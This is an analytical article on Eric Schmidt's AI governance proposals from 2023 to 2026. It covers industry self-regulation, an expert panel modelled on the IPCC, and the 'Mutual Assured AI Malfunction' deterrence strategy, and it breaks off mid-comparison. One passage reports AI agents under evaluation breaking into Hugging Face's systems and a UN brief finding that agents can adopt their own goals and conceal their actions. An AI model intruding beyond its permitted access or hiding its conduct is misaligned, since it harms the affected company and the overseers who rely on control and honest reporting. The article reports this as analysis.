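# Eric Schmidt's positions on AI governance, 2023 to 2026

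## Industry rules and an international expert panel: the proposals of 2023

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive and investor who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He has since turned increasingly to government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). From 2023 on, he proposed that AI companies write their own rules, that an international panel of experts inform governments, and that rival states deter one another from racing ahead. In 2025 he also urged Silicon Valley to focus less on building human-level AI and more on using existing AI.

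Much of Schmidt's influence in Washington comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which he chaired. Congress asked the commission how the United States could out-compete its adversaries in AI and train a workforce to do so, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*. In its March 2021 final report, the commission recommended a "modest down payment" of $40 billion on AI, as Hetzner noted in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. That year Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit with much the same purpose. The privacy group EPIC called it a "privatized version" of the commission and noted that Schmidt's own fund pays for it.

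Schmidt kept investing in AI while he chaired the commission. CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by him and entities connected to him, Fudzilla reported. CNBC found no sign that he broke any ethics rules, and the commission drew its members from industry by design, including executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, according to the copy of the story at Newsio. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* lists a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019 among his ties to Chinese AI. These investments give him a stake in how lightly governments regulate AI, though none of this shows that they influence his advice.

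His positions also depend on two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though Schmidt's own usage varies. The most exact definition he has co-authored is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which requires that an AI "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores models on ten abilities borrowed from human intelligence testing, each worth 10%. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Superintelligence is a much higher standard, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

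### Rules written by the industry

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop developing more advanced systems for six months. Schmidt rejected the idea in an interview that the Australian Financial Review published on 6 April, saying a pause "will simply benefit China" (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He wanted a prompt meeting about guardrails instead. He did not want government to take the lead, because he thought so few officials understood the technology that their response "would be clumsy". He said industry should first "try to get its act together".

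In the same interview, Schmidt said that public concerns about AI "could be understated", because larger versions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show behaviour that nobody understands. He also feared that companies would "rush to release without knowing what we're doing". So in April 2023 he already thought that the danger might be greater than the public feared, that development should continue, and that government should wait, although people often assign these views to opposing camps.

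Schmidt went further in an interview broadcast on 14 May on NBC's politics programme Meet the Press. He would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", since "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", as Al-Sibai quoted him in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*. He said nobody in government "could get it right". Hetzner reported that he also argued that early regulation is "always written in a restrictive way", so the key players should agree among themselves not to race to the bottom.

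The argument is that only the people who build AI systems know what they can do, so only they can say where the limits belong. Officials who legislate without that knowledge will err on the side of prohibition. But companies competing without limits will cut corners to ship first, and an agreement among the leading companies removes that incentive.

His testimony to the House Oversight Committee that spring helps clarify what he meant by "restrictive." Al-Sibai quotes him mocking a European requirement that AI be able to explain itself when used for something critical. He said current systems cannot do that, and neither can a teenager. A rule that no existing product can meet works as a ban. A European legislator could answer that this is the intention, and that a system should stay out of critical uses until someone can explain its decisions.

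The same testimony is hard to reconcile with the NBC interview. Schmidt (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, told Congress on 8 March that decisions about AI belong with "multidisciplinary experts – not just technologists". He also offered three principles for online platforms, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023). Platforms should know where their content came from, know who their users are, and publish how their algorithms work and then "be held to" what they publish, which requires someone outside the company to enforce it. In early April, according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says the tech sector faces a ‘reckoning’*, he wanted an industry organisation to set controls but thought an agreement between government and companies was also critical. The phrase "no way" on NBC is strong and does not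 fit what he had told Congress two months before, although a charitable reading of "premature" is that he meant government should come later.

The heads of the leading companies were meanwhile asking for government involvement. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May at a hearing on rules for AI, documented in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Six days later he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to audit AI companies. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, wrote in the Financial Times that governments should develop policy frameworks and that the United States and Europe should cooperate on them. *How three tech insiders view AI regulation* (Moon, 2023) compared Altman and Pichai with Schmidt and found that his view differed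 from theirs. On 24 May Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) reported that Schmidt had called AI an "existential risk" at a Wall Street Journal event in London. When asked for a remedy, he had none and called it "a broader question for society", which is hard to reconcile with letting a handful of firms set the boundaries.

The claim about expertise had some force in 2023, but by 2026 it is wrong as a general statement, because governments employ people who test frontier models to find out what they can do. The clearest case is the British government's AI Security Institute. In December 2026 OpenAI models cracked what the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* lists as the hardest British cybersecurity test, and the institute warned policymakers that monitoring is advancing too slowly to keep up with the models. In the United States, OpenAI held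 back the general release of GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77*.

The gap in expertise between government and industry could be narrowed. In March 2023 Schmidt himself told Congress that the government needed more AI and software talent. If officials know too little, hiring people who know more is at least as direct a remedy as letting the firms write the rules.

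Events in 2026 gave more support to his word "clumsy". In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-American staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by switching the models off worldwide. Rudaw reported that the order followed a claim, which Anthropic disputed, that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. It also reported that the department lifted the order on 30 June after the company added new safeguards. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) cite the 18-day suspension as an example of reckless intervention, because officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, with no statutory process. They draw the opposite lesson from Schmidt's, however, and argue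 that states should build on laws already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act, so that they do not have to improvise.

Enforcement is the weaker half of Schmidt's 2023 case. In these interviews he named no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement, and the pressure he blamed for the race would also push companies to break it. In an example Prakash gives from that spring, Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese firm Baidu, admitted at the launch of its chatbot that the product was not ready, but said he was releasing it "because the market demands it." Competition has not eased since. In September 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 came out on the same day at half price, as Linford (2026) noted in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*.

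Schmidt's objection to the pause also applies to his alternative. If a six-month pause by American labs gives China an advantage, so does any American agreement that significantly delays the labs or limits their capabilities. On NBC, he partly addressed this by proposing to target only the "worst behaviors" and to seek international agreement on what those are. However, international agreement requires governments, and he had just ruled out having them write the rules.

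Schmidt later became more open to government involvement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang on deterring rival states by threat of sabotage, says that "voluntary industry pauses or attempts to exclude government involvement" cannot change the race between states. Schmidt had always opposed pauses, but leaving government out was close to what he had recommended on television. ITPro reported that he later praised Britain for apparently moving towards regulation made in consultation with industry, in which the state writes the rules and companies advise.

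### A climate panel for AI

The first sign of movement came much sooner, five months after the NBC interview. On 19 October 2023 the Financial Times published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article by Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection. Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), in time for the safety summit that Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park. The panel would gather and weigh AI research for governments, as its model, the UN-backed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), does for climate research.

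The panel would regularly report which AI models exist, what they can do, what risks they pose, who is deploying them, and where they might be in three years. Computer scientists and researchers would run it, and political appointees and diplomats would be excluded. It would neither conduct fundamental research nor propose policy. Suleyman and Schmidt thought these limits would keep its costs low and avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role.

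Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a fuller outline. Suleyman and Schmidt now had five co-authors: Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, the historian Philip Zelikow, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel of experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society around the world, with stable funding to protect their independence. The panel would cover only safety and security, leaving other questions to other bodies. Where there was no agreed way to measure something, it would help develop one, which goes a little beyond the collecting role described in the Financial Times. It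 would also "avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority".

Suleyman and Schmidt left the hard questions for further discussion, including who would pay, how to win broad international support, and how to avoid politicisation. They also gave the panel no power to demand anything from a company. It would protect corporate intellectual property so that firms felt comfortable sharing detailed information, and where firms refused, they wrote, it would use public sources. Because the panel would depend on goodwill, it would learn least about the companies with the most to hide, which is the same enforcement problem as in May.

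The proposed panel is compatible with self-regulation because it would write no rules. Governments could use its findings to legislate, or companies could use them to police one another. Suleyman and Schmidt warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" before lawmakers understood AI, which is a politer version of Schmidt's complaint on NBC. But in May he had argued that outsiders could not understand the technology and so should leave it alone, whereas the October article held that they could understand it if independent experts briefed them. A government that accepted the October claim would lose its best reason for deferring to industry, so the article weakens the May argument. A suspicious reader might add that both proposals delay binding rules.

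Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed a body like the IPCC the same month, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Lewis opposed the idea in *AI hysteria is out of control*, writing that experts were the source of the wildest claims about AI and that the IPCC existed to end debate and shut out dissenters. Lewis argued that a copy for AI would move the debate from the public into the "private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies". Lewis misdescribes the plan as a panel "to regulate the technology", although the proposal expressly excluded regulation. The worry about who picks the experts does not depend on that mistake, and it resurfaced in 2026.

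The more damaging objection to the climate analogy is that the IPCC is slow. Its assessment cycle takes six to seven years, as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. A six-year cycle ending when IPAIS was proposed would have begun five years before ChatGPT's release. A panel on that timetable would describe systems that no one still used. The usual reply is that a panel can keep the IPCC's method of synthesis while publishing far more often. A submission from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested reports every six months, plus special reports when events called for them. Two bodies have since tested whether this approach works.

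### What governments built

Nobody founded an IPAIS. The closest result of the Bletchley summit was the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the nations attending and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy observed, and its arrangement is very close to the October 2023 design for an IPAIS. The United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

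The UN's version is larger and more political. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, then voted 117 to 2 to appoint its 40 members for terms starting in February 2026, with Paraguay and the United States voting against. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate. The panel's remit is much wider than the one Schmidt and his co-authors had in mind. It covers subjects from security to culture and child safety, but excludes military AI. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish its first comprehensive one in 2027, the UN (2026) announced. Like the IPAIS, it may inform but not prescribe. The UN says the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings, has no regulatory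 or enforcement role either.

The panel has worked quickly so far. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the panel had published a brief on the breach, which the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The experts concluded that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The first finding is also relevant to Schmidt's May proposal, because the lapse occurred in an incident involving one of the "key players" he wanted to trust with the boundaries. However, the brief came out as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. According to the UN, the panel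 raised a problem in July that no timetable can fix: conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use.

The UN panel has had more trouble with independence. By Oweke's count, four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. They also object that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems, yet relies on developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do. They say this does not prove capture. In September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman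 and Schmidt had expected a panel to avoid such trouble by making no policy. The UN panel makes no policy, but it ran into trouble within months because people also fight over who gets to state the facts.

By then diplomats were arguing about powers that the IPAIS proposal had left out. Twenty nations and the EU asked the UN that month for a watchdog able to verify compliance, while OpenAI promoted a US-led alternative, Linford reported. Neither the United States nor China joined the request. Days later the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects" global AI rules, although the chiefs of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for them, as Linford (2026) noted in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*. This differed from what Schmidt had expected in 2023, when he wanted the companies to set the limits because he thought government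 would regulate too soon and too hard.

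## Deterrence by threat of sabotage: "Superintelligence Strategy", March 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a limit on AI development that, unlike the pause Schmidt opposed in 2023, would hold for both China and the United States, without requiring them to trust each other. Each would know that if it raced for superintelligence, the other might sabotage the project. Schmidt and his co-authors, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

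### Why a rival would interfere

The argument is that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could soon have weapons that no rival can match, perhaps including a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project early. Promises will not reassure them, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* with the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

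The danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for recursive self-improvement in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A country with a lead of only months could then advance too fast for others to catch up, and its engineers would have little time to check what they were building.

Rivals also have the means to interfere. Training a frontier model requires data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground, most labs have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, and Schmidt and his co-authors hope this will deter it.

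Interference would begin with spying. A rival could then covertly degrade a training run, attack openly through computer networks, strike data centres physically and, as a last resort, attack targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the builder a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike kills fewer people. It also recommends that they separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that data centres running consumer chatbots aren't attacked, and eventually allow inspections. Finally, it advises states not to fortify their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation, which means leaving some of their most valuable infrastructure open to attack.

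"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that powerful states will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone advises, and recommends that they deliberately keep those projects vulnerable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy assess only the prediction and complain that the paper blurs the two. A commenter defending the paper below their article conceded that this "could have been clearer".

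The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the American economy and military, including by making more chips in the United States. Nonproliferation is hard to combine with MAIM because it requires labs to guard their models closely, but MAIM works better if a rival's spies can still get in. To satisfy both, a lab would need security good enough to stop a terrorist group but not the Chinese state. The same commenter counted the theft of a model as a mild form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states.

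### The case against a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that this could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Such a project depends on rivals accepting either permanent inferiority or the risk of a catastrophe. They expect China to accept neither. China could spot a giant compound by satellite, infer its purpose and try to disable it.

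Even the original Manhattan Project gave the United States only a short lead. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) note in *A Cold War Model for AI*, a version of the argument for TIME readers, that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

"Superintelligence Strategy" objects to any bid for monopoly, so a bid by a private lab would be just as threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. In 2023, Schmidt wanted the companies to set their own boundaries. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, those companies are planning something that Schmidt and his co-authors think could provoke an attack.

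### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical and do not come from the works discussed. A state is considering a project with a 30% chance of giving it a decisive advantage. Success would be worth 100 to the state and -100 to its rival. The project costs 20, and sabotage would have a 50% chance of stopping it.

| | No sabotage | Sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of decisive advantage | 30% | 15% |
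| Builder's expected gain | 30 | 15 |
| Builder's gain after paying 20 | +10 | −5 |
| Rival's expected loss, before any retaliation | 30 | 15 |

The project is worth starting without sabotage, but sabotage would lower the expected gain to 15, which is less than the cost, so a builder who believes the threat won't start. The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Sabotage cuts the rival's expected loss from 30 to 15, so it should attack only if it expects to lose less than 15 from retaliation. The example leaves out the chance that the builder loses control, which would make the project less attractive to the builder and more alarming to the rival.

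### Can the rival see what is happening?

The builder will be deterred only if it expects the rival to notice in time. If the rival notices half the time, and sabotage then works half the time, the rival stops only a quarter of projects. The builder's expected gain is 22.5, so it goes ahead. To deter the builder with these numbers, the rival has to catch more than two projects in three.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states can see rivals' AI progress clearly enough for deterrence. Satellites and trade records can help them count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations with its R1 model in January 2025. American analysts might see a bid for superintelligence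 in a Chinese build-up of chips meant for a national cloud service, or they might miss a new model design altogether.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, also found the argument circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state needs good information before it can make a precise threat, and inspections are supposed to supply that information.

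Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025, without Schmidt or Wang. They argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence. In their view, frightened states would strike early with or without MAIM, and inspections would make them less likely to do so by mistake. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, so deterrence can rely on that spying at first and add inspections later. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it answers the circularity objection only if spying works well enough at the start, and DeepSeek suggests it may not.

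### Where is the line?

A builder can also divide its project into small steps. Suppose it takes ten steps, each of which adds three percentage points to its chance of dominance, and the rival expects to lose 10 from retaliation for any sabotage. Sabotaging the whole project would be worthwhile because it spares the rival a loss of 15, but sabotaging a single step spares it only 1.5. A rival that judges each step on its own therefore never attacks, and the builder reaches a 30% chance of dominance.

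Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing". Abecassis adds that a line at fully automated AI research comes very late, because a system doing ordinary software work could quickly be switched to the forbidden research. He would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. That would also delay many of AI's benefits.

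Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help is a clear enough line, and that most projections give rivals months or years to react to it. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines, and that states can leave some doubt about when they would act, keep talking, and use mild sabotage to show that a rival has gone too far. They are right that vague threats can work, and a rival that looks ahead would consider the later steps as well as the current one. But the state building the AI may still misjudge how far it can go, and a misjudgement between nuclear-armed states could be very dangerous.

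### What if sabotage only causes delay?

In the example, sabotage has to work more than a third of the time to deter the builder. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state at all. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier copy if someone tampers with the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly and both kept going, but more slowly.

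The builder's decision also depends on how much a decisive advantage is worth. If it is worth 150 rather than 100, the builder's expected gain under sabotage is 22.5, so it goes ahead. MIRI stresses that states may believe their survival is at stake, in which case almost any chance looks worth taking. Higher stakes also make the rival more willing to accept retaliation.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a related problem. They argued that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, since either way the programme is gone. In the example, the builder saves the full cost of 20 by never starting, but saves less the later it stops. Halfway through, finishing costs only 10 more and still brings an expected 15. The threat is therefore weakest when the project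 is nearly complete, which is also when the project is most dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and its refusal would show others what it intends. They still think that no state would continue if it expected the full response. But "Superintelligence Strategy" claimed that no power would dare try, which is a stronger result than delay and better warning.

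### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Retaliation is the hardest problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If a rival sees a 5% chance that sabotage would set off a war in which it would lose 400, its expected loss is 20, more than the loss of 15 that sabotage would prevent. It would do better to let the project continue, and a builder who knows this can ignore the threat of sabotage. The builder could also promise massive retaliation in advance, which Wildeford and Delaney mention as a risky alternative for the United States.

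This logic is older than MAIM. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of nuclear comparisons, cites a 2022 work by Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers coexist because each would retaliate against attacks on its AI infrastructure. In that work, deterrence protects data centres, whereas MAIM depends on their being vulnerable to attack.

The RAND objection, as Mazarr summarizes it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia.

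Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and compare this to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that vague threats can deter, pointing out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and that no rival seems keen to find out which attacks would trigger one. This example works against them, because if the threat deters China, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

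### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make mutual assured destruction work, including that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, that the victim can see who fired, and that enough weapons survive to strike back. They find each condition missing or doubtful for AI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AGI race, quantifies part of the difference between that race and nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of success, D the destruction the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I the cost of attacking. The attack breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V has to reach (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If π is one in ten, V must be more than nine times D. A secure arsenal therefore makes attacking first almost pointless, and waiting is safe. Waiting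 is unsafe in the model's AGI race because the winner dominates the other side completely, and both sides are ruined if the winner loses control of its AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that much of this criticism does not apply to MAIM, because it depends on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. It therefore needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who did what. They compare it to the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Their argument answers several of the seven points, but Iran is a weak guide to how China and America would treat each other, because it has no nuclear weapons and the United States is far stronger. Without MAD's second strike, the side that is behind also has more reason to act early.

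### Later work

In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, roughly estimated the odds that the prediction will come true. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These personal estimates suggest that someone can take the argument seriously and still expect it to fail. Delaney also notes that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot hope to compete. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove that danger.

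RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite policy. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", from early 2026, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each hides, spreads out and defends its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller likewise want a tougher AI ecosystem and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the worked example, these defences would make sabotage fail more often, so the builder would go ahead. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to come through many small, uneven advances, none of which gives one country total control.

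Another approach is to make American success less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses foreign governments' fear that the United States would use powerful AI to destroy their countries' independence. If the rival in the example expected to lose 40 instead of 100, sabotage would save it only 6, so it would have much less reason to attack. But, as Delaney says, no one can hold a country to promises of restraint once it has won total dominance.

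Mazarr also reports that neither side yet behaves as MAIM predicts. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This is evidence against the claim that states are already close to a MAIM standoff, though attitudes could change quickly if one country suddenly pulled ahead.

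### Schmidt's rival six months behind

In a TED talk in spring 2025, Schmidt illustrated the idea with a scenario in which a rival is six months behind the leader in a race where each advance speeds up the next, so the gap may never close. The rival might steal the leader's work, tamper with its model and finally consider bombing its data centre. Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated the scenario at an AI exhibition in Washington in June.

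*The Age of AI*, the 2021 book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, discusses deterrence in an age of AI and urges rival powers to talk about limits. Fortune suggests that the idea goes back to this book, but that is only loosely true, because the plan to keep the peace by threatening each other's AI projects came with the 2025 paper. A closer forerunner is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which MIRI mentions in its critique. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wanted countries that had agreed to stop frontier AI development to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

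The talks are more alarming than the paper because in Schmidt's scenario deterrence has already failed. The leader has raced ahead and the rival is choosing how to attack. Like Schmidt, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind, but they took this as a reason to doubt that either country would dominate the other. Schmidt thinks the same gap could be enough to start a war. His argument depends on the assumption that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that a short lead becomes permanent.

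## Wide use over a race to AGI: the New York Times essay of August 2025

On 19 August 2025, five months after "Superintelligence Strategy", Schmidt argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was paying too much attention to AGI. He wrote the essay, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, with Selina Xu, a technology analyst who writes about AI in China. New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) reprints long extracts. Several commentators took the essay as a sign that Schmidt had changed his mind.

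### What Schmidt and Xu argued

Schmidt and Xu write that it is "uncertain how soon" anyone can achieve AGI, and that pursuing it meanwhile alienates the public and distracts companies from uses of AI that are possible today. They say China cares far less about surpassing humans and far more about using the technology it has, so the United States could fall behind.

As evidence of a fixation, they cite data centres that can cost more than $100 billion, Meta's signing bonuses of over $100 million for some researchers, and reports that Elon Musk's company xAI was burning through $1 billion a month. They accept that AI already beats the average person at many cognitive tasks and can write code like a junior developer, but they say science has no clear path yet to surpassing human intelligence. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters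 of 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough.

Chinese companies, by contrast, were putting AI into hospitals, electric cars, home appliances and the "superapp" WeChat. Farmers held competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. Alibaba's Quark became China's most downloaded AI assistant, partly because it could help with medical diagnosis. In 2024 the government started its AI+ initiative to spread AI across the economy. Schmidt and Xu think this everyday contact explains why the Chinese are more optimistic about AI. At the World AI Conference they saw grandparents and children gasping at the exhibits.

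Schmidt and his co-author wanted companies to refine and apply the models they already had, because many benefits that people expect from AGI in science, education and health care don't require it. They argued that visible benefits would make the public more enthusiastic about AI. They didn't ask anyone to stop frontier research, but said that uses should advance along with it. That December, Schmidt was more specific in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (2025). He wanted companies to train workers and make powerful models accessible to smaller businesses, and government to work with industry and research institutions on open-source AI.

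The essay therefore questions when AGI will arrive and whether it should be the overriding goal, but not whether it is possible. "AGI skepticism" is a misleading label for this position unless it refers only to timing and priorities.

The evidence on timing is also weaker than it looks. Schmidt and Xu begin with AGI, but then say there is no "clear path" to AI that surpasses humans, which is a higher standard. Researchers could be close to matching humans without knowing how to go further. The survey respondents doubted current methods, but that doesn't show how soon someone might find better ones.

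### A change of mind?

The essay appeared after talk of AGI had cooled. Goldman (2025), in *硅谷风向突变*, the Chinese edition of a Fortune article, reports that many people saw OpenAI's GPT-5, released early that month, as only a modest improvement. Sam Altman, who had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, now called it "not a super-useful term". The AI researcher Andrew Ng and the White House adviser David Sacks called AGI overhyped.

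The day after the essay, Wallace-Wells (2025) wrote in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* that Schmidt, a "longtime A.I. booster", had "shifted gears". The political scientist Henry Farrell saw a bigger reversal. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell credits Schmidt with doing more than anyone to shape a "New Washington Consensus". Its adherents believe that competition with China matters most, that AGI is close, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that America's great advantage is its control of advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also lists Schmidt among the people who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Farrell thought Schmidt now seemed to be concluding that the bet on AGI was a bad one, which would remove much of the reason for holding China back.

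The podcast This Machine Kills argued instead that Schmidt holds his views on diffusion (the spread of existing AI into everyday use), AGI and great-power rivalry all at the same time. Its evidence includes *AI Could Usher in a New Renaissance*, a Wall Street Journal article that Farrell attributes to Schmidt and dates to a few months before the essay. The two articles differ most on these points:

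| | Wall Street Journal | New York Times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | AI at the level of top scientists is likely by the end of the decade | The date of AGI is uncertain |
| Route | Systems might learn to train themselves on data they generate | No clear path to surpassing humans, and experts see a need for new designs |
| Benefits | AGI could speed up drug discovery and personalise education | Existing models can already deliver many of AGI's supposed benefits |

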